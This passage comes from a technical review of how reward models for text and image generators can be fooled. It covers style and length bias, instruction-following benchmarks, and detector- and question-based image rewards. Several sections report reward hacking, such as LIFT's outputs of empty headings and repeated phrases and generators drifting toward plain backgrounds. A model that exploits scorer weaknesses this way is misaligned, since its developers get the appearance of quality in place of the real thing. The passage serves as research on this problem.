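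The clause therefore raised the score by 0.19, while the correct fact raised it by 0.01. If these scores came from a Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.01 would mean people prefer the correct sentence 50.25% of the time. In reinforcement learning, a model would gain far more reward from adding such clauses than from using the right term. When a reward model reacts too strongly to style, it is harder for training to correct factual errors, just as differences in an image's finish can outweigh a correct count. This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how often reward models behave this way.

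### Subtle errors against richer style

Liu, Yao and colleagues built their benchmark to measure both effects at scale across chat, code, maths and safety. Except on some safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answers, so a reward model can't find the correct one by picking the stronger writer. In chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors and people then checked the results. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

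Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three, the correct answer has the richer style in three, and the wrong answer does in the other three. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model in 2024, averaged 70.1% accuracy over all the comparisons. When the wrong answer had the richer style, the model's accuracy fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

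Answers matched for style still differ somewhat in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a scorer that favours length would lose some accuracy even on these pairs.

Newer scorers do much better on this benchmark. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. If the average weights the nine comparisons equally, the scorer's accuracy on the three where style favors the wrong answer must be at least 78%, even if it makes no mistakes on the other six. The old and new scorers are the same size, so better training probably explains most of the gain. A 2024 result on style bias is therefore a poor guide to scorers in use now. However, the benchmark tests only the scorer, and a model being optimized may produce styles that the benchmark doesn't contain.

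### Changes that should not matter

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues tested the robustness of reward models by altering items from RewardBench, an older benchmark of correct and incorrect answers. They used 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Since each change either preserves the meaning or affects both answers alike, the correct answer should still score higher. Some changes are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" after each line of the correct code and "good" after each line of the wrong code.

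In RewardBench's maths items, every correct solution puts its result in a LaTeX box, while every wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had evidently come from recognizing the format.

To fix this, the researchers trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way, with results in percent.

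| RewardBench category | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | Paraphrase training, original items | Paraphrase training, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The new scorer loses less accuracy than the standard scorer when the wording changes, but it is less accurate on the original items in every category. On safety, it is less accurate even on the altered items. Training that pulls the scores of similar texts together may also shrink the gap between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, since their texts are similar too. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and the lower accuracy on the original items could have other causes.

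Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure a finer effect. A scorer can still rank the correct answer first while becoming less sure of it, so they track the Bradley–Terry probability that the correct answer wins. For each pair of answers they record how far this probability falls after a change. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls:

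$$\hat e = \frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta M)}$$

One study tested 26 scorers on RM-Bench's pairs, applying five changes to the prompts and five to the answers. On the chat pairs, adding a meaningless web link to the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 13 scorers. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms did so for 20, and translating the answers for 22. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, despite its high RM-Bench score, had effect sizes of 0.26 for the link, 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation.

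The web link is the clearest of these tests because it has nothing to do with the answer. Synonyms are harder to interpret. If two answers differ only in whether they say "superposition" or "entanglement", replacing those words with looser ones could hide the error the scorer is supposed to detect, which would justify lower confidence. Zang and colleagues describe synonyms and translation as changes that alter an answer's "semantic core", although elsewhere they treat the altered answers as equivalent.

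### Scoring an answer without its question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a scorer checks that an answer fits the prompt or mainly whether it looks good on its own. The test removes the question from the scorer's input on maths problems. In the terms used for images, what remains is close to the answer's general appeal, $a(y)$. The scorers learned from labels of correct and incorrect reasoning rather than from people's preferences.

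Removing the question changed the scores less than removing the first half of the solution, the last half, or everything but the final answer. It also preserved the ranking of candidate solutions better than removing the first half did. The researchers then had a small scorer choose among solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four maths tests. Without selection, the model averaged 64.4%.

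| Candidates | With the question | Without the question | Without the first half of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| 8 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 |

Selection without the question kept about four fifths of the gain with 16 candidates, but only half with 4. These fractions are imprecise because all the gains are about 2 points or less.

The scorers did use the question when it was there. Scores changed moderately when the researchers paired a solution with a different problem, and most when they replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. A solution that uses 12 where the question now has 47 should get a different score, but the researchers measured only the size of the change, so the results don't show whether the scores moved in the right direction.

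A maths solution also usually repeats much of its question, so a scorer can reconstruct the problem from the working. But a list of four good restaurants doesn't show that the user asked for exactly three, so a scorer that can't see the prompt should be unable to detect the error. These experiments don't include prompts of that kind. They suggest that a scorer can judge reasoning fairly well from the reasoning alone, but they provide little evidence about word limits or omitted instructions.

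### Exact instructions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that comes closer to the stop-sign problem. The researchers added an exact instruction, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, to each of 160 prompts. Each prompt has four answers from the same language model, and only one follows the instruction, so random guessing would score 25%. A program checked compliance, and the researchers confirmed by hand that following the instruction had not made the answer worse in other ways.

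| Scorer | Exact instructions (%) | Factuality (%) | Staying on topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 78.5 | 95.4 |

The dedicated reward models almost always detect an answer to a different question, but they make far more mistakes with exact instructions, scoring an answer that breaks one above an answer that follows it. A larger model doesn't necessarily help. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version got 44.4% of the exact-instruction items right and the 70-billion version 41.9%. Newer models may well do better than those in the table, but *VERA* (October 2026) still reprints 2025 results for comparison.

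Real prompts often contain several instructions. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 prompts with an average of 5.4 instructions each. Some of these instructions appear in earlier turns of a conversation or in a system prompt, where a developer sets general rules for the model. For each prompt, one language model wrote eight answers, and people or programs judged whether each answer followed each instruction.

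One answer counts as better than another only if it follows every instruction the other follows and at least one more. Reviewers also removed pairs in which the worse answer was better written or the two differed greatly in style. The remaining pairs are like two equally polished images with different numbers of stop signs, so a scorer can't do well by rewarding polish.

Scores are Kendall correlations, where 1 means all pairs are in the right order and 0 means half are. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest among the dedicated reward models, at 0.133, or about 57% of pairs in the right order. For rules in system prompts it scored 0.039, barely better than guessing. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513 when it compared whole answers, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 when it judged each instruction separately. People scored 0.755.

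The same Skywork scorer had picked the right answer out of four 66.3% of the time in RewardBench 2. A likely reason for the gap is that each item there tests one added instruction, which all three wrong answers break. In Wen and colleagues' pairs, the worse answer may follow four instructions out of five. They also found that rankings get less accurate as the number of instructions rises. Language scorers thus also seem weak on secondary content, though the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to that weakness.

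The results for counts differ more from those for images. When general language models checked instructions one at a time, they judged those about numbers and formats more accurately than those about style or social situation. Counting items in a list is evidently easier for a language model than counting objects in a photograph is for an image scorer.

There is less reason to blame preference training for Wen and colleagues' results than for those of the image experiments. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 0.048 when it compared whole answers, while LMUnit, a scorer built on it, scored 0.081. But Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.181 when it checked each instruction on a list separately, so it could detect some violations that had little effect on its overall judgement.

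### Length as a stand-in for quality

The best-known shortcut in language reward models is length. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length, as Xu, Dong and colleagues recount. Researchers also observed that year that language models tend to write longer answers after reinforcement learning. Later studies found the same problem in training without a separate reward model. A method called ODIN is meant to separate length from the rest of the reward.

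Length can be a reasonable clue to quality, since a fuller answer is often more useful. But when a prompt asks for at most 100 words, a reward model that favours length gives a higher score to an answer that exceeds the limit, so compliance and score have a negative covariance. The same preference could reduce omissions, because a longer summary has more room for caveats, though the extra words could equally go to other content.

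Zang and colleagues lengthened both answers in a pair, and only 4 of their 26 scorers lost significant confidence. The other 22 may still have length bias, which appears when one answer is longer than the other. RM-Bench compares answers of different lengths, although its richer styles combine length with formatting.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives some evidence that larger reward models depend less on style. The team trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used them to train language models. They tested the language models on ArenaHard, where another language model rates answers, and scored them with and without a correction for style. The correction lowered scores more for the language models trained with smaller reward models.

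Optimizing against a reward model no longer always lengthens answers. After training with the 72-billion-parameter scorer, the team saw less repetition and padding. But they had capped responses at 12,000 tokens, and unfinished responses typically got low scores, which also discouraged long reasoning. The shorter output therefore doesn't prove that the scorer had no length bias.

### Instruction following before and after training

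Several of these projects also trained language models, but most then measured only overall quality. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues report that outputs obtained with their paraphrase-trained reward model beat those from a standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. Zang and colleagues used each of ten reward models to train two language models, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and answer styles, and had GPT-5 compare each pair. The more a reward model's confidence had dropped in their audit, the worse the second language model did, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This shows that fragile reward models can harm training, but a win rate doesn't measure whether the language model omitted a caveat or broke a word limit.

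Malik and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning using 17 different reward models and reported an average over nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1. Nine reward models that shared the starting model's lineage and had suitable training data raised this to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their own RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69. Within this range, a higher RewardBench 2 score didn't lead to a noticeably better trained model. The averages don't separate instruction following from the other skills.

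*Nemotron-Cascade* provides the clearest measurement. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, then used it to train three language models for about 800 steps without a KL penalty. IFEval measures how often an answer follows all the instructions in a prompt that a program can check, such as word limits. IFBench does the same with less familiar and harder instructions. In a later stage, the team added a reward from a program that checks whether answers follow instructions.

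| Model | Test | Before | After training on the scorer | After adding the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, always reasons first | IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 |
| | IFBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | 42.1 |
| | ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 |
| 8B, reasoning optional | IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| | IFBench | 21.2 | 24.5 | 40.5 |
| | ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| 14B, always reasons first | IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 |
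| | IFBench | 24.3 | 25.6 | 40.4 |
| | ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 |

Training on the scorer made all three models much better on ArenaHard but much worse at following checkable instructions. Their IFEval scores fell by 14 to 21 points, so training degraded this ability rather than just neglecting it. IFBench scores didn't fall, perhaps because the models followed its instructions so rarely that the scores had little room to drop. Image generators that already place objects badly show a similar pattern.

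The team says the decline occurred because the training prompts resembled IFEval's, so the new habits carried over to the test, and because the scorer rewarded qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. Such a conflict is plausible. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues dropped their strictest word-level rules because answers that followed them were often worse in other respects. If that also holds for IFEval's instructions, compliant answers would have lower scores on average, and the covariance account would predict a decline.

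Another possibility is a side effect of the network's shared weights, especially since no KL penalty kept the models close to their starting point. Comparing the scores of compliant and non-compliant answers from the starting model would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

The scorer got 95.2% on the original RewardBench, but that benchmark has no category for exact instructions, so the result did not reveal the scorer's weakness in judging them. The team was more careful with maths, removing maths prompts from this stage because they considered the scorer less reliable there. In an early run that included them, the result on a 2025 maths competition fell by 2%.

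The recovery in the last column shows that the models could still learn to follow instructions once they were rewarded for it. It doesn't show how much of their original skill they had kept, because this stage trained them on around 100,000 examples with instructions of the kinds that IFEval tests, plus others modelled on a training set for IFBench.

None of these training experiments counts omitted caveats, reversed relations or individual factual errors before and after optimization. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench test reward models on factual errors, but none of the benchmarks described here gives a separate score for reversed relations, dropped negations or omissions. Training on preferences could plausibly produce the drug-trial summary without the age limit, but these experiments have not measured that effect.

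### When only the instructions count

Conversely, when the reward only checks whether an answer follows the instructions, quality goes unscored. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives the example of a badly written summary that earns full marks for staying under 300 words. In early experiments, rewarding compliance alone lowered the models' ArenaHard results. For the two models that always reason before answering, the researchers therefore gave no reward to answers that failed the check and added a preference score to the reward for those that passed.

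*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares three OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. In all three cases, the later model followed more instructions but gave worse answers to the underlying requests.

*LIFT* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a set of prompts with checkable instructions. The IFEval score rose from 71.2% to 76.4%, but results fell on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two broader tests of instruction following. By step 180, some high-reward outputs contained only the words an instruction had demanded. By step 390, outputs included section headings with nothing under them and long repetitions of a single phrase. Training on the paper's own data, with a reward that also covered content, raised the IFEval score by only 1.1 points but slightly improved results on both broader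 tests.

Rewarding only required content can also reduce padding. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the reward for some prompts covered only what an answer had to contain. Final answers got shorter during training, while the IFBench score rose by 14 points to 77.8%. The team's explanation is that unnecessary text earned no reward and sometimes broke an instruction.

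## Rewards computed by object detectors and rules

A program that counts the stop signs in an image can reward a generator for drawing the four that a prompt requests, even if people choosing between images rarely count them. GenEval already checks objects, counts, colours and positions in this way. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used these checks as a training reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in their Flow-GRPO experiments.

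### From detections to a reward

The detector outlines the objects in each generated image, and the reward then depends on the type of prompt. For counting prompts it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the number of objects detected and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the number requested. If the prompt asks for four stop signs, an image with four earns 1, an image with three or five earns 0.75, and an image with two earns 0.5.

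GenEval itself gives only a pass or a fail. The graded version helps because group-relative training depends on differences in reward within a group. Suppose four images show two, three, three and three signs. All of them fail, so a pass-or-fail reward would be the same for each and provide no training signal. The graded rewards give the image with two signs an advantage of about −1.73 and the others about +0.58, which makes three signs more common. Once some images have four signs, those with three start to fall below the group's average reward.

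For position and colour prompts, an image receives part of the reward if it has the right number of objects, and the rest if the position or colour is also right. An image of a mug on the wrong side of a plate therefore receives more than an image of a mug with no plate.

Liu and colleagues generated training prompts from GenEval's templates and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of the objects. They included more prompts for the tasks that were hardest for the generator, with seven of every 17 about position, five about counting and three about attribute binding.

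| GenEval task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Passaro and colleagues had barely improved the same generator's position accuracy by training it on PickScore with SERF, so the reward caused much of the earlier failure. But the two experiments also used different prompts and training methods, which may explain part of the difference.

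A detector reward doesn't always work this well. Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026), in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, used GenEval feedback to train one-step image generators. With SANA Sprint, position accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73, but counting accuracy rose only from 0.59 to 0.61. With SDXL Turbo, counting rose from 0.48 to 0.63, but position only from 0.09 to 0.14. The gains from a detector reward evidently also depend on the generator and the training method.

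### Tests beyond the training prompts

Because the same program supplied the reward and the test score, part of the 0.95 could reflect images that suit this detector. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the generator on prompts that differed from the training prompts. Training on 60 kinds of object raised its accuracy on 20 other kinds from 0.26 to 0.84 for position and from 0.53 to 0.86 for counting. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised its accuracy on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48, so the generator learned something about quantity that extended to larger numbers, but it still got most of these prompts wrong.

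On T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ more from the training prompts than GenEval's do, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545. Numeracy rose from 0.593 to 0.675, while texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724. The spatial gain is good evidence that the generator had learned more than GenEval's templates.

Tang and colleagues compared FLUX.1-dev before and after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval's reward, using benchmarks with short and long versions of their prompts. The longer prompts gave a very different result.

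| Test of FLUX.1-dev | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations, short prompts | 0.769 | 0.851 |
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations, long prompts | 0.758 | 0.577 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout, short prompts | 0.766 | 0.726 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout, long prompts | 0.819 | 0.445 |

The trained generator left out objects included in long prompts, such as candles and a tent. GenEval prompts are single short phrases, so training never rewarded the generator for following a whole paragraph.

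Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Space Right*, found a similar loss with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model's average over seven scores from three other benchmarks fell from 78.4 to 51.9 after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval. It fell to 59.1 and 65.4 with two other training algorithms, so the decline isn't specific to Flow-GRPO.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the gains on T2I-CompBench++, even allowing for longer prompts. Tan and colleagues' generator also seems to have deteriorated more generally. Its average ImageReward score fell from 0.74 to −1.32, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments even the version trained without a KL penalty fell only from 0.87 to 0.44. The two teams used different test prompts, but a gap this large suggests that their training runs differed in some important way. Testing both trained generators on the same long prompts would help separate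 the effect of the reward from that of the training settings.

### Image quality with and without a KL penalty

The detector reward covers objects, counts, colours and positions, but not whether the image looks good. Liu and colleagues measured how image quality changed on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. The DeQA model rates damage such as distortion and blurred texture.

| Version | GenEval | DeQA | LAION aesthetic score | ImageReward |
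|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

The two trained versions score equally well on GenEval, and only the other scores show that one produces badly degraded images. Training with the penalty took longer but preserved nearly all the original quality.

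Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early, which is roughly all that Gao and colleagues had found it to do for language models. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that it mainly delays the problem, because runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. Liu and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they report quality scores at equal GenEval accuracy, while Liang and colleagues describe what the images looked like. The results may also differ because the penalty discourages moving away from the starting generator, and the one Liang and colleagues used had little quality to preserve. They ran Stable Diffusion without guidance, which left it with a GenEval score of only 0.20 before training.

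He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to reduce the drawbacks of the penalty by applying it only to suspicious images. For each image, they take the share of the batch it beats on the training reward and subtract the average share it beats on two other scorers, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but an average of 20% on the other scorers has a gap of 0.75. They report that penalizing roughly the 10% of images with the largest gaps was enough to prevent reward hacking. They also periodically replace the starting generator with a more recent version so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. With a counting reward, however, an image of four stop signs could look suspicious merely because it is plain.

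### What names and boxes leave out

GenEval's 80 object categories include stop signs and giraffes but not lanterns, and its detector cannot identify the black liquid in a red mug. Newer detectors remove this limit by accepting almost any object name, but they still have the limits of bounding boxes.

A bounding box records only an object's horizontal and vertical extent in the picture. *Visual-CoG* (2025) works out relations such as "left of" from the centres of the boxes. The boxes for a bird and a cage can be the same whether the bird is inside the cage or in front of it. Boxes also don't show which way a dog is facing, or whether it is chasing the cat or running from it. Tang and colleagues saw maps and jackets floating in mid-air after training on GenEval. A jacket in the correct part of the picture can earn the full reward even if nothing is holding it up.

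Tang and colleagues show that detectors also make mistakes when one object partly hides another. This could lead a generator to spread objects out, and GenEval's position check already requires some distance between them. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone often produced simplified scenes with no background, even though the requested objects were correct. This is probably because a busy background can hide objects or cause false detections, so plain images get higher rewards on average. In the covariance account, background detail covaries negatively with the reward. This bias would help when a prompt asks for a white background but hurt when it asks for a crowded market.

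Rules for written text involve similar choices. Liu and colleagues used a text reader to reward accurate lettering:

$$r = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}},\, 0\right)$$

Here $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns the text in the image into the requested text, and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. Suppose the prompt asks for a sign that says "OPEN" and the image shows "OPEN 24 HRS". Removing the extra text takes seven edits, so the reward is 0. The rule in *DualHeads* (2026) gives the same image a reward of 1 because the requested text appears somewhere in what the text reader detects. Under that rule, a generator can add any amount of unwanted text without lowering its reward. Neither rule scores the rest of the image. Training on Liu and colleagues' rule without a KL penalty raised text accuracy from 59% to 93%, but DeQA fell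 to 3.66. With the penalty, accuracy reached 92% and DeQA stayed at 4.06.

### SpatialReward

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, extended these checks to free-form prompts and to properties that boxes can't capture. Their reward takes three steps:

1. A fine-tuned VLM turns the prompt into a list of things the image must contain and things it must not. The list covers objects, numbers, attributes, relations and written text.
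2. Specialized models check the image. An object detector finds and counts objects, CLIP identifies colours, and other models estimate orientation and depth and read text.
3. Another VLM receives the boxes and the results of these checks, reasons step by step about each relation, and gives it a score.

The total adds the scores for required relations and subtracts the scores for forbidden ones. The count check gives $e^{-|N_{\mathrm{gen}}-N_{\mathrm{ref}}|}$, so a count that is off by one scores 0.37 whether the prompt asked for two objects or ten. An orientation check passes if the estimated angle is close enough to the requested one. For text, the score multiplies the match in wording by the share of the text's box inside the right object, so a perfectly spelled word that is half off its sign scores 0.5.

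To test the results, the team built SpatRelBench, a benchmark of about 2,000 items on complex relations, orientation, three-dimensional arrangement, and the placement and number of written texts. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards, using the same prompts and settings for each.

| Reward used in training | GenEval counting | GenEval position | SpatRelBench orientation | SpatRelBench overall |
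|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| PickScore | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| SpatialReward | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

This compares rewards more fairly than comparing Flow-GRPO with SERF does, and again PickScore barely improved position. ImageReward's 0.70 is surprising because it can't distinguish left from right in photographs and barely improved position when Ba and colleagues trained a related generator on it. ImageReward may score correct layouts slightly higher, and group-relative training may have magnified that difference because Zhou and colleagues' prompts were all about spatial relations. They also write that "all reward models" were trained on these prompts, so they may have adapted ImageReward itself. In either case,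 the result is a reason not to assume that training on a preference scorer can never improve position.

Without the specialized models' checks, the GenEval score fell from 95.2% to 70.3%. Removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 94.2%, but lowered the SpatRelBench score from 37.1% to 27.9%. The reasoning therefore seems to help mainly with relations that can't be determined from simple geometry. The paper's main results report 0.42 for the full method on SpatRelBench, and it is unclear why this differs from the 37.1% here.

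SpatRelBench also uses specialized models as judges, so it may miss some of the same errors as the reward. On 500 images, SpatialReward's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's judgements, compared with 0.51 for UnifiedReward. That is better than the alternatives, but it still leaves plenty of errors that a generator could exploit.

SpatialReward did less well in an outside test by Tan and colleagues. When they trained the same generator on it, the generator's average on their seven scores fell from 78.4 to 77.4, and its score for two-dimensional layout fell from 82.9 to 76.2. This is far better than the 51.9 they got with GenEval's reward, but they didn't see the general improvement in spatial accuracy that Zhou and colleagues had found.

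Tan and colleagues' own scorer, SpatialCritic, chooses which tools to use for each claim. To check that a palm tree is closer to the camera than a blue umbrella, it can locate both objects and then estimate their depth. Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM on 4,389 image pairs to select tools and interpret the results. The trained model picked the correct image in 95.1% of their test pairs, compared with 84.9% for the original VLM. Using SpatialCritic as the reward raised the seven-score average to 81.9, or 83.9 when training also moved from simple skills to combinations of them. Training on GenEval 2 with a different algorithm reached 82.3 without moving from simple to combined skills, so the other evidence for choosing tools flexibly is mixed.

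The checks listed for SpatialReward don't cover style or background. For the prompt "four stop signs to the left of a brown giraffe, white background", they could reward the signs, the giraffe's colour and the arrangement, but not the white background.

### Adding a preference score

The obvious remedy is to combine a detector, which checks the objects, with a preference scorer, which judges the overall look. *Visual-CoG*, for example, adds a learned scorer's overall rating to its checks. Such a mixture can still overlook faults that both scorers miss, like the structural artifacts that Hong and colleagues found with every type of reward they studied. The usual form is a weighted sum:

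$$R = w_d\, r_{\mathrm{detector}} + w_p\, r_{\mathrm{preference}}$$

The weights determine how large a lead in preference score must be to outweigh an error. With Flow-GRPO's counting formula, an image with three signs instead of four loses 0.25 of the detector reward. It still gets a higher total reward than an image with four signs if its lead in preference score, multiplied by $w_p$, is more than $0.25\,w_d$. The loss is 0.5 when one object out of two is missing, but only 0.1 when one out of ten is missing, so the same weights discourage a missing object much more when the count is small. SpatialReward's exponential formula would subtract 0.63 in all three cases.

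Weighting the detector reward and the preference score equally doesn't give them equal influence. Suppose half the images in a group pass the detector's check, earning 1 instead of 0, while the preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two are independent, the preference score contributes less than 0.2% of the variance in the total. But once every image in the group passes, they all earn the same detector reward, so the preference score alone determines which images training favours.

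Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval with equal weights. The table compares this with training on each reward separately, using both GRPO and their own method, which learns to predict each reward from the unfinished image.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, separate runs | 0.962 | 0.360 | 0.301 |
| GRPO, all three together | 0.771 | 0.339 | 0.280 |
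| Their method, separate runs | 0.976 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| Their method, all three together | 0.924 | 0.313 | 0.277 |

With the same weights, GRPO lost much more GenEval accuracy than the other method, which lost more of the HPSv2.1 score, so the trade-off also depends on the training method. Part of the loss may be temporary, because all runs lasted 300 iterations and the combined runs drew only a third of their prompts from each dataset. In a separate comparison, adding HPS to GenEval restored richer backgrounds while keeping the requested objects. Liang and colleagues caution that shortcuts can still take over if training goes on long enough, and recommend stopping early.

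A stricter option is to count the preference score only when the image passes the detector's check, as *Nemotron-Cascade* did for written instructions. A polished image that lacks the requested stop sign then gets no credit. But a correct image that the detector misreads also gets none, and a group in which every image fails provides no training signal.

Rules against unwanted content need similar care. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that added needless decoration when trained on preferences alone. A constraint reward removed the decoration, but applying it to every prompt also replaced harmless background detail with flat white. The team therefore made the constraint depend on the intent behind each prompt. Even then, an audit of 205 failures found unrequested or garbled text, and photographic images where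 the prompt specified another style.

In the same work, the choice of reward combination affected which prompts got worse results. On 1,000 validation prompts, one version of the trained generator clearly lost to the original on 204, and a version with a different reward combination lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups.

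## Scoring each requirement of an image prompt separately

Developers can split an image prompt into its requirements, ask a VLM about each one, and combine the answers into a score. A VLM can answer questions about how many stop signs an image contains, whether the background is white, and whether a dog is chasing a cat. An object detector can count the stop signs, but it can't judge the background or the chase.

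### From a prompt to a list of questions

The table lists six questions about an image for the prompt "four stop signs to the left of a brown giraffe, white background". The image matches the prompt except that it shows three signs. For each question, the table gives an invented probability that a VLM answers as the prompt requires.

| Requirement | Question | Answer called for | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
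| Stop signs | Are there stop signs? | Yes | 0.99 |
| Four of them | How many stop signs are there? | Four | 0.10 |
| A giraffe | Is there a giraffe? | Yes | 0.99 |
| Brown | Is the giraffe brown? | Yes | 0.97 |
| To the left | Are the signs to the left of the giraffe? | Yes | 0.95 |
| White background | Is the background white? | Yes | 0.98 |

The simplest score is the share of answers that match the prompt, here five out of six, or 0.83. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) automated this. GPT-3 listed the elements of a prompt and wrote two questions about each, one with the answer "yes" and one with the element itself as the answer. A second language model answered the questions from the prompt alone, and *TIFA* dropped any question on which the two models disagreed. A VLM then answered the remaining questions from the image. Across 800 images, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.60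 with people's ratings of how well the images matched their prompts, compared with 0.33 for CLIP's similarity score (CLIPScore).

A plain list of questions can give an image credit for details of an object that isn't there. If the image has no giraffe, a VLM may still answer "yes" when asked whether the giraffe is brown. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), another method from 2023, arranges the questions in a graph to prevent this. As Saxon, Jahara and colleagues explain in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), a question counts as satisfied only if the VLM answers "yes" to it and to every question it depends on. The giraffe's colour and the position of the signs both depend on there being a giraffe, so an image without one fails three of the six requirements, and would fail more if the prompt included more details about the giraffe.

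### Two ways to average

Counting answers treats a VLM that is 51% sure the same as one that is 99% sure. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, introduced Soft-TIFA, which keeps the probabilities. It asks one question for each requirement and combines the $N$ probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k, \qquad \mathrm{GM} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{N} p_k\Big)^{1/N}$$

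The image with three signs gets 0.83 by the first and 0.67 by the second. Suppose a prompt has ten requirements, and the VLM is certain that an image meets nine of them but gives the tenth a probability of 0.05. The arithmetic mean is 0.905, and the geometric mean is 0.74. With three requirements and the same failure, the means would be 0.68 and 0.37. One mistake lowers the score less in a longer prompt by either measure, though the user still gets a wrong image.

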